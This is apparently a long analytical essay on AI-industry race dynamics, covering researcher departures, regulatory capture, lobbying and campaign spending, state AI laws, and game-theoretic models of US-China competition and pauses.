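Researchers who change jobs take what they know with them, including which experiments failed. This knowledge can help a new employer a good deal even if the recruit discloses no trade secrets. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work. Apple alleges that OpenAI used its internal codenames to extract confidential information from prospective hires.

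In Armstrong and colleagues' model, losing staff who help the runner-up catch up makes the leader less careful when capabilities are public, because the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. With an enmity of 0.5, if departing staff help the runner-up close half of a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Paying to keep its researchers therefore also lets the leader stay more careful than it could if a follower poached them.

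Recruits can also tell their new employer how far their old one has got. This can do harm even if the lead stays the same, because the labs in the three-lab example run a higher risk of catastrophe when they know their relative positions.

Safety methods also spread when employees change jobs, which helps safety. If all knowledge spread immediately, developers would have no lead to race for, as in Gan's case of immediate publication. Job moves spread knowledge too slowly and unevenly to have that effect, so they shorten the lead but don't remove the prize for winning.

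### Should worried researchers leave?

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked researchers who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies. He accepts in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) that there are real reasons to stay, since insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough. He also rejects each company's argument that it must win because only it would use AI morally, since he believes none of them is prepared to build AI safely. Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that aims to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

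In the staff-preference model, a lab might become less safe if people took his advice. Suppose a fifth of the staff have a θ of 1 and no interest in speed, and the rest have a φ of 0.25 and no interest in safety. The two pressures cancel, and the lab chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the safety-minded fifth leave and the lab replaces them with people like the rest, safety falls to 0.275. Benton says safety researchers have the same fear, that less conscientious people would replace them. He left anyway to join METR, which independently assesses risks from AI systems. He did so because he doubts that anyone will have the political will to restrain the companies while outsiders can't see what happens inside them.

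This calculation assumes that the people who left had been putting pressure on the lab. In the model, θ matters only because staff would demand more pay, or quit, if safety fell. A frightened employee who would stay at the same salary whatever the lab did effectively has a θ of zero. Coxon described colleagues like this to *Time* magazine, in a passage that Bengio quotes. They had accepted that the race was happening and thought they could only "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible. If most worried employees behave this way, their leaving does little to reduce the pressure on the lab.

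Some departures may increase the pressure by making other people's threats to leave more believable or encouraging them to speak out. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that after Coxon resigned, some important employees who had stayed at the company said openly that they too thought the race between AI developers might end in catastrophe.

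OpenAI's history is not encouraging for people who hope to change a lab from within. Alexander recounts, partly from an article in *The New Yorker*, that Amodei hired Page Hedley as a policy adviser in 2017, while working at OpenAI. Hedley proposed a coalition of labs to avoid an arms race, and recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. According to Alexander, Amodei's safety faction usually lost these fights. OpenAI's staff did force a change in November 2023, but the change they wanted was the return of their chief executive. By then, Amodei and several colleagues had left and founded Anthropic, which gave safety-minded researchers another place to work but also added a strong competitor to the race.

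Alexander himself opposes a general exodus. He uses the name SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") for the position that worried companies should stop and worried employees should quit, whatever their rivals do. According to the summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander supports a worldwide pause but doesn't expect one. He thinks that without a pause, much of humanity's chance of survival depends on companies that take the danger seriously, and that calling on them and their staff to stop would reduce that chance.

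The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that precautions are expensive, so a company can afford them only if it has some market power and a lead over its competitors. If the leaders paused now, the followers would catch up, and companies would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which makes staying at an AI company look less dangerous. Mechanize, which was hiring software engineers, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the company.

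Mowshowitz agrees that a worldwide pause probably won't happen and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He still expects a reasonable amount of quitting and protest to help without a pause, though he isn't sure. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects to the principle behind staying in the race. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that a plan for the good companies to build dangerous AI first and then make it safe is functionally the same as an openly domineering race for supremacy. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. His objection is partly persuasive against labs that race because they distrust each other, as in Tan's model.

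Many well-informed researchers have stayed at AI labs, but *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) gives a reason to discount this as evidence that staying is right. Funding, status and job prospects in AI safety all favour people who get on with the labs, and Douglas has heard of people who applied to safety fellowships mainly as a fast route to a lab job. Junior researchers also tend to be cautious about criticising possible employers. Many people would therefore stay even if staying were wrong, though this doesn't show that it is.

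A worried researcher may say she stays because she has influence and because somebody worse would replace her if she left. These two common reasons are in tension. A lab has little reason to listen to someone it could easily replace, and losing someone it couldn't easily replace would slow it down. Both reasons can hold for someone whose influence comes from her position, such as the person who decides whether a model is safe to release. The case for leaving is therefore strongest for researchers who mainly make models more capable and weakest for those with real authority over releases.

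### An objective or a constraint?

Labs usually want to keep their researchers as a means to other goals. A modeller must still decide whether to include staff preferences in the lab's payoff or treat them as a constraint on its actions.

Adding researchers' safety preferences to the lab's payoff works if the lab can make up for lower safety with higher pay. The lab then behaves as though it valued each unit of safety at θ − φ. But some researchers have already made so much from their shares that a raise may not persuade them to stay. Suppose the lab can't do without its staff, and they would all resign if safety fell below 0.5 but don't otherwise care about it. The lab then chooses a safety level of 0.5, as in the top row of the table.

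The two cases give different results if safety becomes twice as costly, so that profit before wages is 1 − 2(s − 0.4)². Staff who would accept money in place of some safety now get a safety level of 0.45, because it is cheaper for the lab to pay them more. Staff who would resign still get 0.5, as long as the lab can stay in business. A modeller can put staff preferences in the payoff to study a modest change in wages, but should use a constraint to study a threat of mass resignation like the one at OpenAI.

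Researchers influence a lab only while it needs them. Some already worry that their bargaining power will shrink as AI does more of the work of building new models. If automation halves the research payroll, it also halves the effect of the staff's wishes on the wage bill. The lab in the top row of the table then lowers its safety from 0.5 to 0.45, while the lab in the bottom row raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.35 because it has to please fewer people who want to go faster.

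## Regulatory position

A company's regulatory position is its standing under the rules that apply to it now and any that lawmakers may pass later. Every AI lab has to care about it, because a government can delay a model, forbid its sale or fine its developer. Some labs want to prevent a law. Others may want a law that costs their rivals more than it costs them. A lab may also want a rule that binds every developer, including itself, because it wants the whole race to slow down. A company with any of these aims might publish safety policies, hire lobbyists and praise sensible regulation, but the aims have very different effects on safety.

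### Restraint that keeps a law away

Getting a law passed takes effort, and people will make that effort only if the law would improve things enough. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) shows that companies can therefore prevent a law by improving things a little in advance.

Suppose a law would raise safety from 0.4 to 0.8. Consumers value each 0.1 at $1 million, and a successful campaign for the law would cost them $3 million. They would gain $4 million in safety, so they campaign. If the company voluntarily moves to 0.5 first, the law would add only $3 million, which no longer exceeds the cost of the campaign. The company can then stay at 0.5 instead of having to reach 0.8. Consumers are no worse off, because their net gain is $1 million either way. But people who face the same danger and could never have joined the campaign, such as foreigners, miss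 out on the other 0.3.

Maxwell and colleagues found that companies released less toxic material when membership of conservation groups grew. They took growing membership as a sign that regulation was more likely, but it could also mean that customers and employees had come to care more about pollution, so fear of regulation may not be the whole explanation.

The same motive fits easily into the funding model, where a lab's profit is 1 − (s − 0.4)². Let a law that would cost the lab L arrive with probability 1 − s, so that a more careful lab is less likely to provoke it. Expected profit is then

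1 − (s − 0.4)² − L(1 − s),

which is highest at s = 0.4 + L/2. If L is 0.2, the lab chooses 0.5. It gives up 0.01 of profit and lowers the expected cost of the law from 0.12 to 0.10.

A profit-seeking lab with safety-minded staff could choose the same 0.5, because its staff accept lower pay in return for more safety work. It would differ from a lab that fears regulators in the safety work that outsiders can't see. Suppose regulators can see only half of a lab's safety work, and only that half affects the chance of a law. The lab that fears regulators then raises its visible work to 0.6 and leaves its hidden work at 0.4, which still averages 0.5. Employees can see both halves, so the lab that wants to please them raises each to 0.5.

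When several labs face the same law, each is tempted to leave the restraint to the others. If the chance of a law depends on the average safety of three labs, each lab gets only a third of the benefit of its own caution and chooses a safety level of 0.43, although all three would do better if they all chose 0.5. Fear of a law therefore gives the labs a reason to agree on voluntary standards, but each lab also has a reason to cheat. The agreement would last only while the labs feared a law. If Congress took away the states' power to regulate AI and put nothing in its place, L would fall to zero and all three labs would return to 0.4.

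### Laws that cost rivals more

Voluntary restraint can also provoke a law, and a company may want it to. Innes and Sam (2008) list both possibilities among the reasons companies cut pollution voluntarily. A company that has already paid for a precaution loses little if the law requires it of everybody, while its dirtier rivals have to start paying.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why driving up competitors' costs can be a better way to hurt them than a price war. A large company that cuts its prices loses money immediately and may never get it back. If it can raise its rivals' costs instead, prices go up, and it profits even if the rivals stay in business. Salop and Scheffman include product standards and other government regulations among the ways to do this, and write that a mandatory standard may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless to the predator".

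In their model, one large firm sets the price and many small firms follow it. A rule benefits the large firm if it raises the price the firm can get for its present output by more than it raises the firm's average cost. For example, suppose customers buy 100 − p units of AI service at price p. Small labs together supply p units, or p − t if a rule costs them t per unit. A large lab supplies the rest at a cost of 10 per unit, plus any cost the rule adds.

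| Cost of the rule per unit | Price | Large lab's profit | Small labs' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 30 | 800 | 30 |
| 2 for the large lab, 10 for small labs | 33.5 | 925 | 23.5 |
| 6 for the large lab, 10 for small labs | 35.5 | 761 | 25.5 |
| 10 for the large lab, small labs exempt | 35 | 450 | 35 |

With these numbers, the large lab gains only if the rule costs it less than half as much as it costs the small labs. In the third row, the rule costs the small labs more than the large lab, but the large lab still loses. Critics who show that big companies can comply more easily have therefore not shown that big companies benefit.

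The fixed costs of regulation can hurt small companies more than large ones. An audit costing $20 million would hardly matter to a company with billions in revenue but could close a start-up. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warns that AI companies may lobby for safety standards or limits on computing power because these would put smaller competitors at a disadvantage.

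People who accuse a company of seeking such rules usually call it "regulatory capture". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a much broader definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. The paper argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators have to learn about it from the companies they regulate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture doesn't require corruption. An official who hears mostly from three labs may sincerely come to see the problem as they do.

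A lab that wants a law to burden others will ask for precautions it already takes, so the law adds little to the lab's own safety. The law might still make a catastrophe less likely by stopping careless rivals. But agreement is harder when rivals suspect that the lab wants to burden them. Suppose an even-handed rule would benefit a rival by 1, and a rule slanted against it would harm it by 3. The rival should support the proposal only if it is more than 75% sure that the rule is even-handed.

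A developer can also push the burden onto its own customers. According to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Google and Microsoft urged the European Union to regulate the companies that build products on general-purpose models instead of the companies that make the models. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a rule of that kind can make products less safe. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI, a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. Suppose they split it equally, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. (Safety can go above 1 in this model.)

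| Rule | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Final product must reach 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Developer must reach 1.2, final product 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

Without a rule, the developer and the specialist each add 1 unit of safety, for a total of 2. If the law makes only the specialist responsible for reaching 1.6, the developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to provide all 1.6. The developer earns more, and the product is less safe than with no law.

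### Asking to be bound

The last row of that table shows that a company can profit from a rule that binds it. Each company would like the other to spend more on safety, but neither will spend more alone. A rule that makes both spend more works as a commitment device, binding each company in a way the other can rely on. In the model, customers pay more for a safer product, and there is no catastrophe or race.

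In a race, regulation benefits a developer by slowing its rivals down. A lab in the Prisoner's Dilemma loses by pausing alone but would gain from a mutual pause, so it should race while lobbying for a law that makes every lab pause. The racing firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model have the same reason to want common limits.

The aim of securing a rule that slows every lab does not improve safety until the rule exists, since the lab keeps racing in the meantime. Once the rule exists, this aim could improve safety far more than fear of a law, because the lab wants the rule to work. A lab that wants to prevent a law prefers voluntary standards, and a lab that wants to burden its rivals prefers standards that it already meets. A lab that really wants everyone to slow down should accept a rule that burdens it heavily and want inspectors in every lab, including its own.

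### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies have started to spend heavily on lobbying in Washington. Four years ago Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had no federal lobbyists, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Meta spent nearly $6 million and Alphabet, Google's parent company, $5.3 million.

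Lobbying spending is growing much faster at the AI specialists than at the older companies. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. By comparison, Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) and $5.9 million in the same quarter of 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

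These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying came to about 17 cents per $1,000 of revenue. The sums also don't show what the companies asked for. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among Anthropic's subjects. Export controls mostly hurt Chinese rivals, while safety standards would bind Anthropic as well. One company's lobbyists can therefore pursue two of the three aims at the same time.

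Campaign money is more revealing because the groups that spend it take sides. AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Most of the spending came from two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. According to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), one network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, while the other, Public First, favours stricter safeguards. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and its other large donors include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna. Public First's main backers include Anthropic.

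The two networks fought hardest over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore defeated Bores but didn't get a friendlier nominee, though it may have mainly wanted to frighten other lawmakers. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

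Leading the Future's spending is good evidence that its donors want to prevent state laws. Anthropic's money is harder to interpret, because it would look the same whether Public First wanted a rule that binds everyone or one that suits Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that it not spend the money on elections, and that Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

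### What the state laws cost

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, an amount Anthropic earned in less than eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires published frameworks and incident reports, and it protects whistleblowers.

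Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before it became law. The endorsement committed Anthropic to little new, because it had already had a published safety framework for two years. OpenAI had written to California's governor that August, asking the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with the US government. OpenAI had done both, so its proposal would have exempted it from almost all new duties. Both companies expressed support for the RAISE Act when New York's governor signed it in December 2025, and called for a federal law.

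OpenAI supported New York's RAISE Act while its president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund Leading the Future's campaign against one of the law's authors. Brockman gave as an individual, and he and the company may want different things. Both could also prefer a single mild federal law and find New York's tolerable until they get one. Leading the Future spent about eight times the maximum fine for a first violation to defeat one politician, so its donors can't have been worried mainly about what the act would cost. They were more likely worried about stricter laws to come, or about having to follow different rules in fifty states.

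### Whom the companies' proposals would burden

In the summer of 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies published plans for AI policy. Axios compared the plans of Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who all want outsiders to test frontier models. *AI's manifesto war*, also from Axios, added the plans of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who put more weight on open models that anyone can download and modify. It also covered a petition from more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs.

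| Proposal | Burden on the proposer | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: a federal agency that can block a model's release from its first day, with tighter controls on chips and on copying models through their outputs | High, since the agency could block Anthropic's models | Other frontier labs, and Chinese labs above all |
| Hassabis: a standards body that the industry funds and the government oversees, with voluntary reviews that could become binding | Low at first | Start-ups and open-model developers, if selling a model comes to require approval |
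| Altman: an American-led international forum that certifies countries and companies | Moderate, since OpenAI would need a certificate too | Countries and companies that fail to get one |
| Huang: support for open models | None, and more customers for Nvidia's chips | Labs that sell closed models |
| Zuckerberg: powerful AI for everyone | Little | People whom misuse would harm |
| Lab employees: international tools for slowing AI development | Possibly the value of their own shares | Every frontier lab |

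Amodei's plan would burden Anthropic the most, which is some evidence that Anthropic wants a rule that binds everyone. But the US government had already restricted or delayed access to frontier models twice that summer, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. A company that expects the government to block its models anyway may prefer an agency with published procedures, even if it cares only about profit.

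The employees' petition is better evidence of a wish to slow the whole race, because many signatories probably own shares in companies that a slowdown would affect. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape the petition. According to Axios, he also wants government, not any one company, to decide the pace of development. A lab might take that position because it wants a common rule, or because it wants to continue until it is forced to stop.

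### Sacks and Amodei

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, believes Anthropic's proposals are an attempt at regulatory capture. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026), he thinks Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, which would shut out start-ups and open models. He compares Amodei's proposed regulator to the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argues that models would wait in line for approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, caught up. He also thinks AI is too powerful to centralise.

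Amodei replied in August 2026 that it depends on what is in the regulation. He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a certain level, or apply only to the most advanced models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the cost of computing. He also said he wanted rules that leave room for open models.

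Exemptions are a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups. In the last row of the pricing table, the exempt small labs expand and the large lab loses almost half its profit. Exemptions are a weaker answer for open models, because the best of those are now at the frontier too. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3, which anyone can download, reached frontier-level performance. A rule for frontier models would cover it, and its developer can't recall or monitor downloaded copies.

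Exempting start-ups also doesn't help Anthropic's largest competitors, so Anthropic might still gain from a strict rule if it could comply more cheaply than OpenAI. But Google has far more lawyers and lobbyists than Anthropic, so making compliance expensive would be an odd way to try to beat Google.

Sacks's concerns about delay and the regulator's independence are better founded. Any system of approval before release would cause delay, and an agency that starts out independent can come to rely on the companies it oversees. Kahn replies that the public is better off with some safety regulation than with none. He accepts that restaurant chains find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but notes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He also points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content,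 though such rules slow development much less than an approval process would.

Researchers who study capture in AI policy have mostly worried about the opposite danger. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 policy experts, who were mainly concerned that industry influence would leave AI with weak rules or none. A company can capture a regulator by persuading it to do very little. Leading the Future's campaign is a clearer attempt at this than anything Anthropic has proposed.

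Sacks and Amodei could settle part of their dispute by estimating what a particular bill would cost each developer. If Anthropic kept supporting a bill that would cost it more than it would cost OpenAI or Google, Sacks's charge of regulatory capture would be hard to defend. If Anthropic supported only rules it already follows, the charge would have some merit, even if start-ups were exempt.

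## What states want from AI

Governments write the rules that AI companies lobby over, and the United States and China also compete with each other. Models of that competition usually assume that a state wants security and gets it by staying ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes this assumption and traces it to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who argued that a clear imbalance of power prevents war because the stronger side can get what it wants without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to attack. If he was right, every month the leading country spends on safety checks gives its rival time to catch up and makes the leading country less secure.

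The argument works only if the weaker side does nothing while the other pulls ahead. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it is finished. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when developers are most likely to lose control. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over data centres that look harmless. But they think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving extremely fast. So a state can hold a small lead fairly safely but gains little security from it, and a lead large enough to make the state secure might start a war.

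### When a pause serves a state that wants to win

Roussel and colleagues keep the assumption that states want supremacy and ask when such a state would pause anyway. In their May 2026 model, a state gets a payoff of 1 if it builds superintelligence first and safely, and 1 − W if its rival does. W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1 and as much as the winner when W is 0. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −C, which can be far worse than the worst defeat.

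A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while a state that pauses has no such risk. Racing also makes a state faster. Two evenly matched states each win half the time if both race or both pause, but if only one races, it wins 82% of the time at the model's lower setting for technological uncertainty. The most hostile case is W = 1.

1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5.
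2. A state that breaks the pause gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This falls below 0.5 once C exceeds 1.59, so above that level neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause.
3. If the rival is racing, racing back is worth 0.425 − 0.15C. Pausing leaves only an 18% chance of winning and an 82% chance that a reckless rival wins. It is the better choice only if C exceeds 8.86.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Result |
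|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Stag Hunt |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |

At C = 3, a state should pause if it is more than 48% sure that its rival will, but at C = 10 it does not need to be that sure. When people say that a pause is in a state's interest, they could mean either threshold.

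The first threshold falls from 1.59 to 0.81 if W drops to 0.7, because losing is then less bad. Doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence lowers the threshold to 0.76, because speeding up is then less likely to decide who wins. Now suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. It will pause once C exceeds 1.35, even if the other state races, but the trailing state would break a mutual pause until C reached 3.56. Between those values, the leader pauses and the trailing state races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

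A "pause" in this model is a slow and perfectly safe race, because one side still wins the prize. A moratorium that kept everyone from building superintelligence for decades would probably be worth less than 0.5 to each side. If it were worth 0.25 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the threshold would rise from 1.59 to 3.63. The 15% is also a judgement, which Roussel and colleagues base partly on surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale.

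The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed have been cited as evidence that governments take the danger from AI more seriously than they used to. The trend since then is less clear. According to Rendall and colleagues, the US government set out in early 2025 to dismiss all its probationary employees, who included most of its AI specialists.

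### Trailing states

Whether a trailing state gambles depends on how hostile it is and how good its technology is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge of a technology grows by chance. In every period, each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A state gets 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, where e is enmity, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster.

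A single decision shows the main result. Suppose winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e. A state is sure to lose if it waits, so waiting is worth −e. Its crude system has a 40% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 40% chance of failing harmlessly, after which the state loses. Deploying is therefore worth −0.2 − 0.4e, which is better than waiting if e is above 1/3. If the state is further behind and the system has only a 10% chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, deploying is better only if e is above 2/3.

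A state too far behind to catch up therefore gives up, and a friendly one can accept losing. A laggard is dangerous when it is hostile and only moderately far behind. If it catches up, it may become more careful, because it can get the same performance from a system it understands better. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a narrow lead makes the leader less careful, so a wide gap is safer, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model a gap can be more dangerous than a tie.

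Better safety technology can also make a disaster more likely. In the example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Above about 20%, neither deploys anything while one is ahead, and both choose the weaker version if they draw level. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the overall chance of disaster, though research that cut it to almost nothing would still be worth having.

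These results bear on American export controls, which aim to keep China behind. If the controls turn China from a close rival into a frustrated one that still has a chance of winning, they could make it more reckless, and they may also raise its enmity. Controls strict enough to leave China no chance would make it less reckless. Stafford and colleagues warn against basing policy too directly on these results, since reducing enmity may work better than adjusting the gap between rivals. In their model, less enmity never makes a disaster more likely.

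### Minding the gap

A state may also mind its rival's gains from a deal that makes both better off. Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains. A model can represent it by subtracting r times the rival's payoff from the state's own. A state with r = 0 ignores its rival's gains, and a state with r = 1 cares only about the gap between the two payoffs. At r = 1, mutual pausing, mutual racing and a catastrophe that destroys both sides equally are all worth zero, because none of them changes the gap.

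Few governments can be that indifferent to their own survival, but a smaller r can still make an agreement unstable. In the Stag Hunt from the start of this subject, where a mutual pause is worth 3 and racing alone is worth 2.5, a mutual pause is stable only if r is at most 1/6. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs of 10 and 2, it is stable for r up to 0.8. Their case for restraint therefore depends less on whether the United States and China resent each other's gains than on whether a mutual pause is worth five times as much as racing alone.

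This fits a more general result. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern with relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but matters much less if the game in absolute gains isn't already a Prisoner's Dilemma, and less still if there are more than two competitors.

States that care only about the gap between themselves and the average of their rivals are more willing to make a deal when more rivals stay outside the deal. For example, a deal might give one state a gain of 3 and its partner a gain of 5. If there are no other states, the first state refuses, because it would fall behind by 2. If it has three rivals and two of them stay outside the deal, the rivals' average rises by only 1.67, so the first state gains 1.33 on them and signs.

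Joseph Grieco disputed this result in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), objecting that Snidal's choice of assumptions let him avoid the realists' case. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argued that states compare percentage gains and that new states usually appear when an old one breaks up. Under those assumptions, concern with relative gains can keep blocking cooperation as the number of states rises. The dispute matters less for AI because only two countries, the United States and China, are near the frontier, and adding many more governments to a treaty would do little to reduce their concern about each other's gains.

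### Three reasons to build a bomb

Nuclear weapons are the best-studied case of states deciding whether to build a dangerous technology. Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) sets out three explanations, which he calls models in a very informal sense.

- Under the security model, a state builds the bomb to protect itself from foreign threats, above all from other nuclear weapons.
- Under the domestic politics model, the bomb serves politicians or agencies with interests of their own.
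- Under the norms model, having the bomb, or refusing it, shows what kind of country a state is, for instance a modern one.

The security model explains many decisions to build nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union responded to the American bomb, China to American threats, India to China, and Pakistan to India. The model also explains some cases of restraint. South Africa built six weapons when it feared a Soviet-backed attack and destroyed them in 1991, after the threat had gone.

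But the same events often fit another explanation. India tested its device ten years after China did, a long delay if the motive was protection. In May 1974 Indira Gandhi's government was facing a national railway strike, and the test made it more popular for a while. Sagan concluded that each model explains some cases well and others badly, and that a policy suited to one motive can backfire against another. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, a 2025 reply, agrees that domestic politics and norms matter but finds that security concerns shape both.

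All three explanations can apply to AI, but states also have an economic reason to want it. AI can make a whole economy more productive, which a warhead can't do. A government that didn't care about security, votes or status would still want AI for this reason.

### The race to the Moon

Prestige is a hard motive to prove because governments seldom admit to it, but the Apollo programme is an exception. A 1958 White House statement, reprinted in *Exploring the Unknown*, listed national prestige as one of four aims for space technology, alongside defence, scientific discovery and the urge to explore. In *Evaluation of Space Program*, his report to President Kennedy of 28 April 1961, Vice President Lyndon Johnson (1961) gave "leadership" as the goal and picked a Moon landing by 1966 or 1967 as the first dramatic project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union. A few days later,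 Brooks (1961), in *Recommendations re the National Space Program*, made a similar case to Johnson on behalf of the House space committee and stressed prestige.

Memos like these are written to persuade, so a secret recording of a meeting on 21 November 1962 is better evidence. James Webb, the head of NASA, told Kennedy that the Moon landing was one of the agency's top priorities. SpaceNews reports that Kennedy wanted it to be "the" priority for the whole government, in order to beat the Russians. He hoped to show that the Americans had started behind and "by God we passed them". He also said "I am not that interested in space", though Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo* explains that he was talking mainly about space science.

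Kennedy sought prestige through Apollo to compete with the Soviet Union for influence over other countries, so a defender of the security model could argue that security explains Apollo too. But a state seeking prestige would choose different projects from one seeking only military security. The latter would have had little use for astronauts on the Moon and would have spent the money on missiles and satellites.

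The United States lost interest in the Moon race once it had won. After landing on the Moon in July 1969, it cancelled the last three planned missions and made its final landing in December 1972. Seeking prestige didn't rule out cooperation, since Kennedy proposed a joint expedition with the Soviet Union in September 1963. NASA also took accidents seriously. After a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967, it flew no crews for twenty months. But that failure was public, and a state that wants prestige has less reason to fear a danger the public can't see.

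### The United States

American leaders talk as though they are in a race. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

American decisions have been less consistent. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. A state that believed the winner would take everything wouldn't sell its only serious rival the most important input. Supporters said the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That makes sense in a long commercial contest but not in a short race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues take the decision as a sign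 that the government has not consistently tried to race.

Policy then became more restrictive. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes a rule that took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the data centres are. Within a year, the same administration had sold China better chips and restricted its access to chips abroad.

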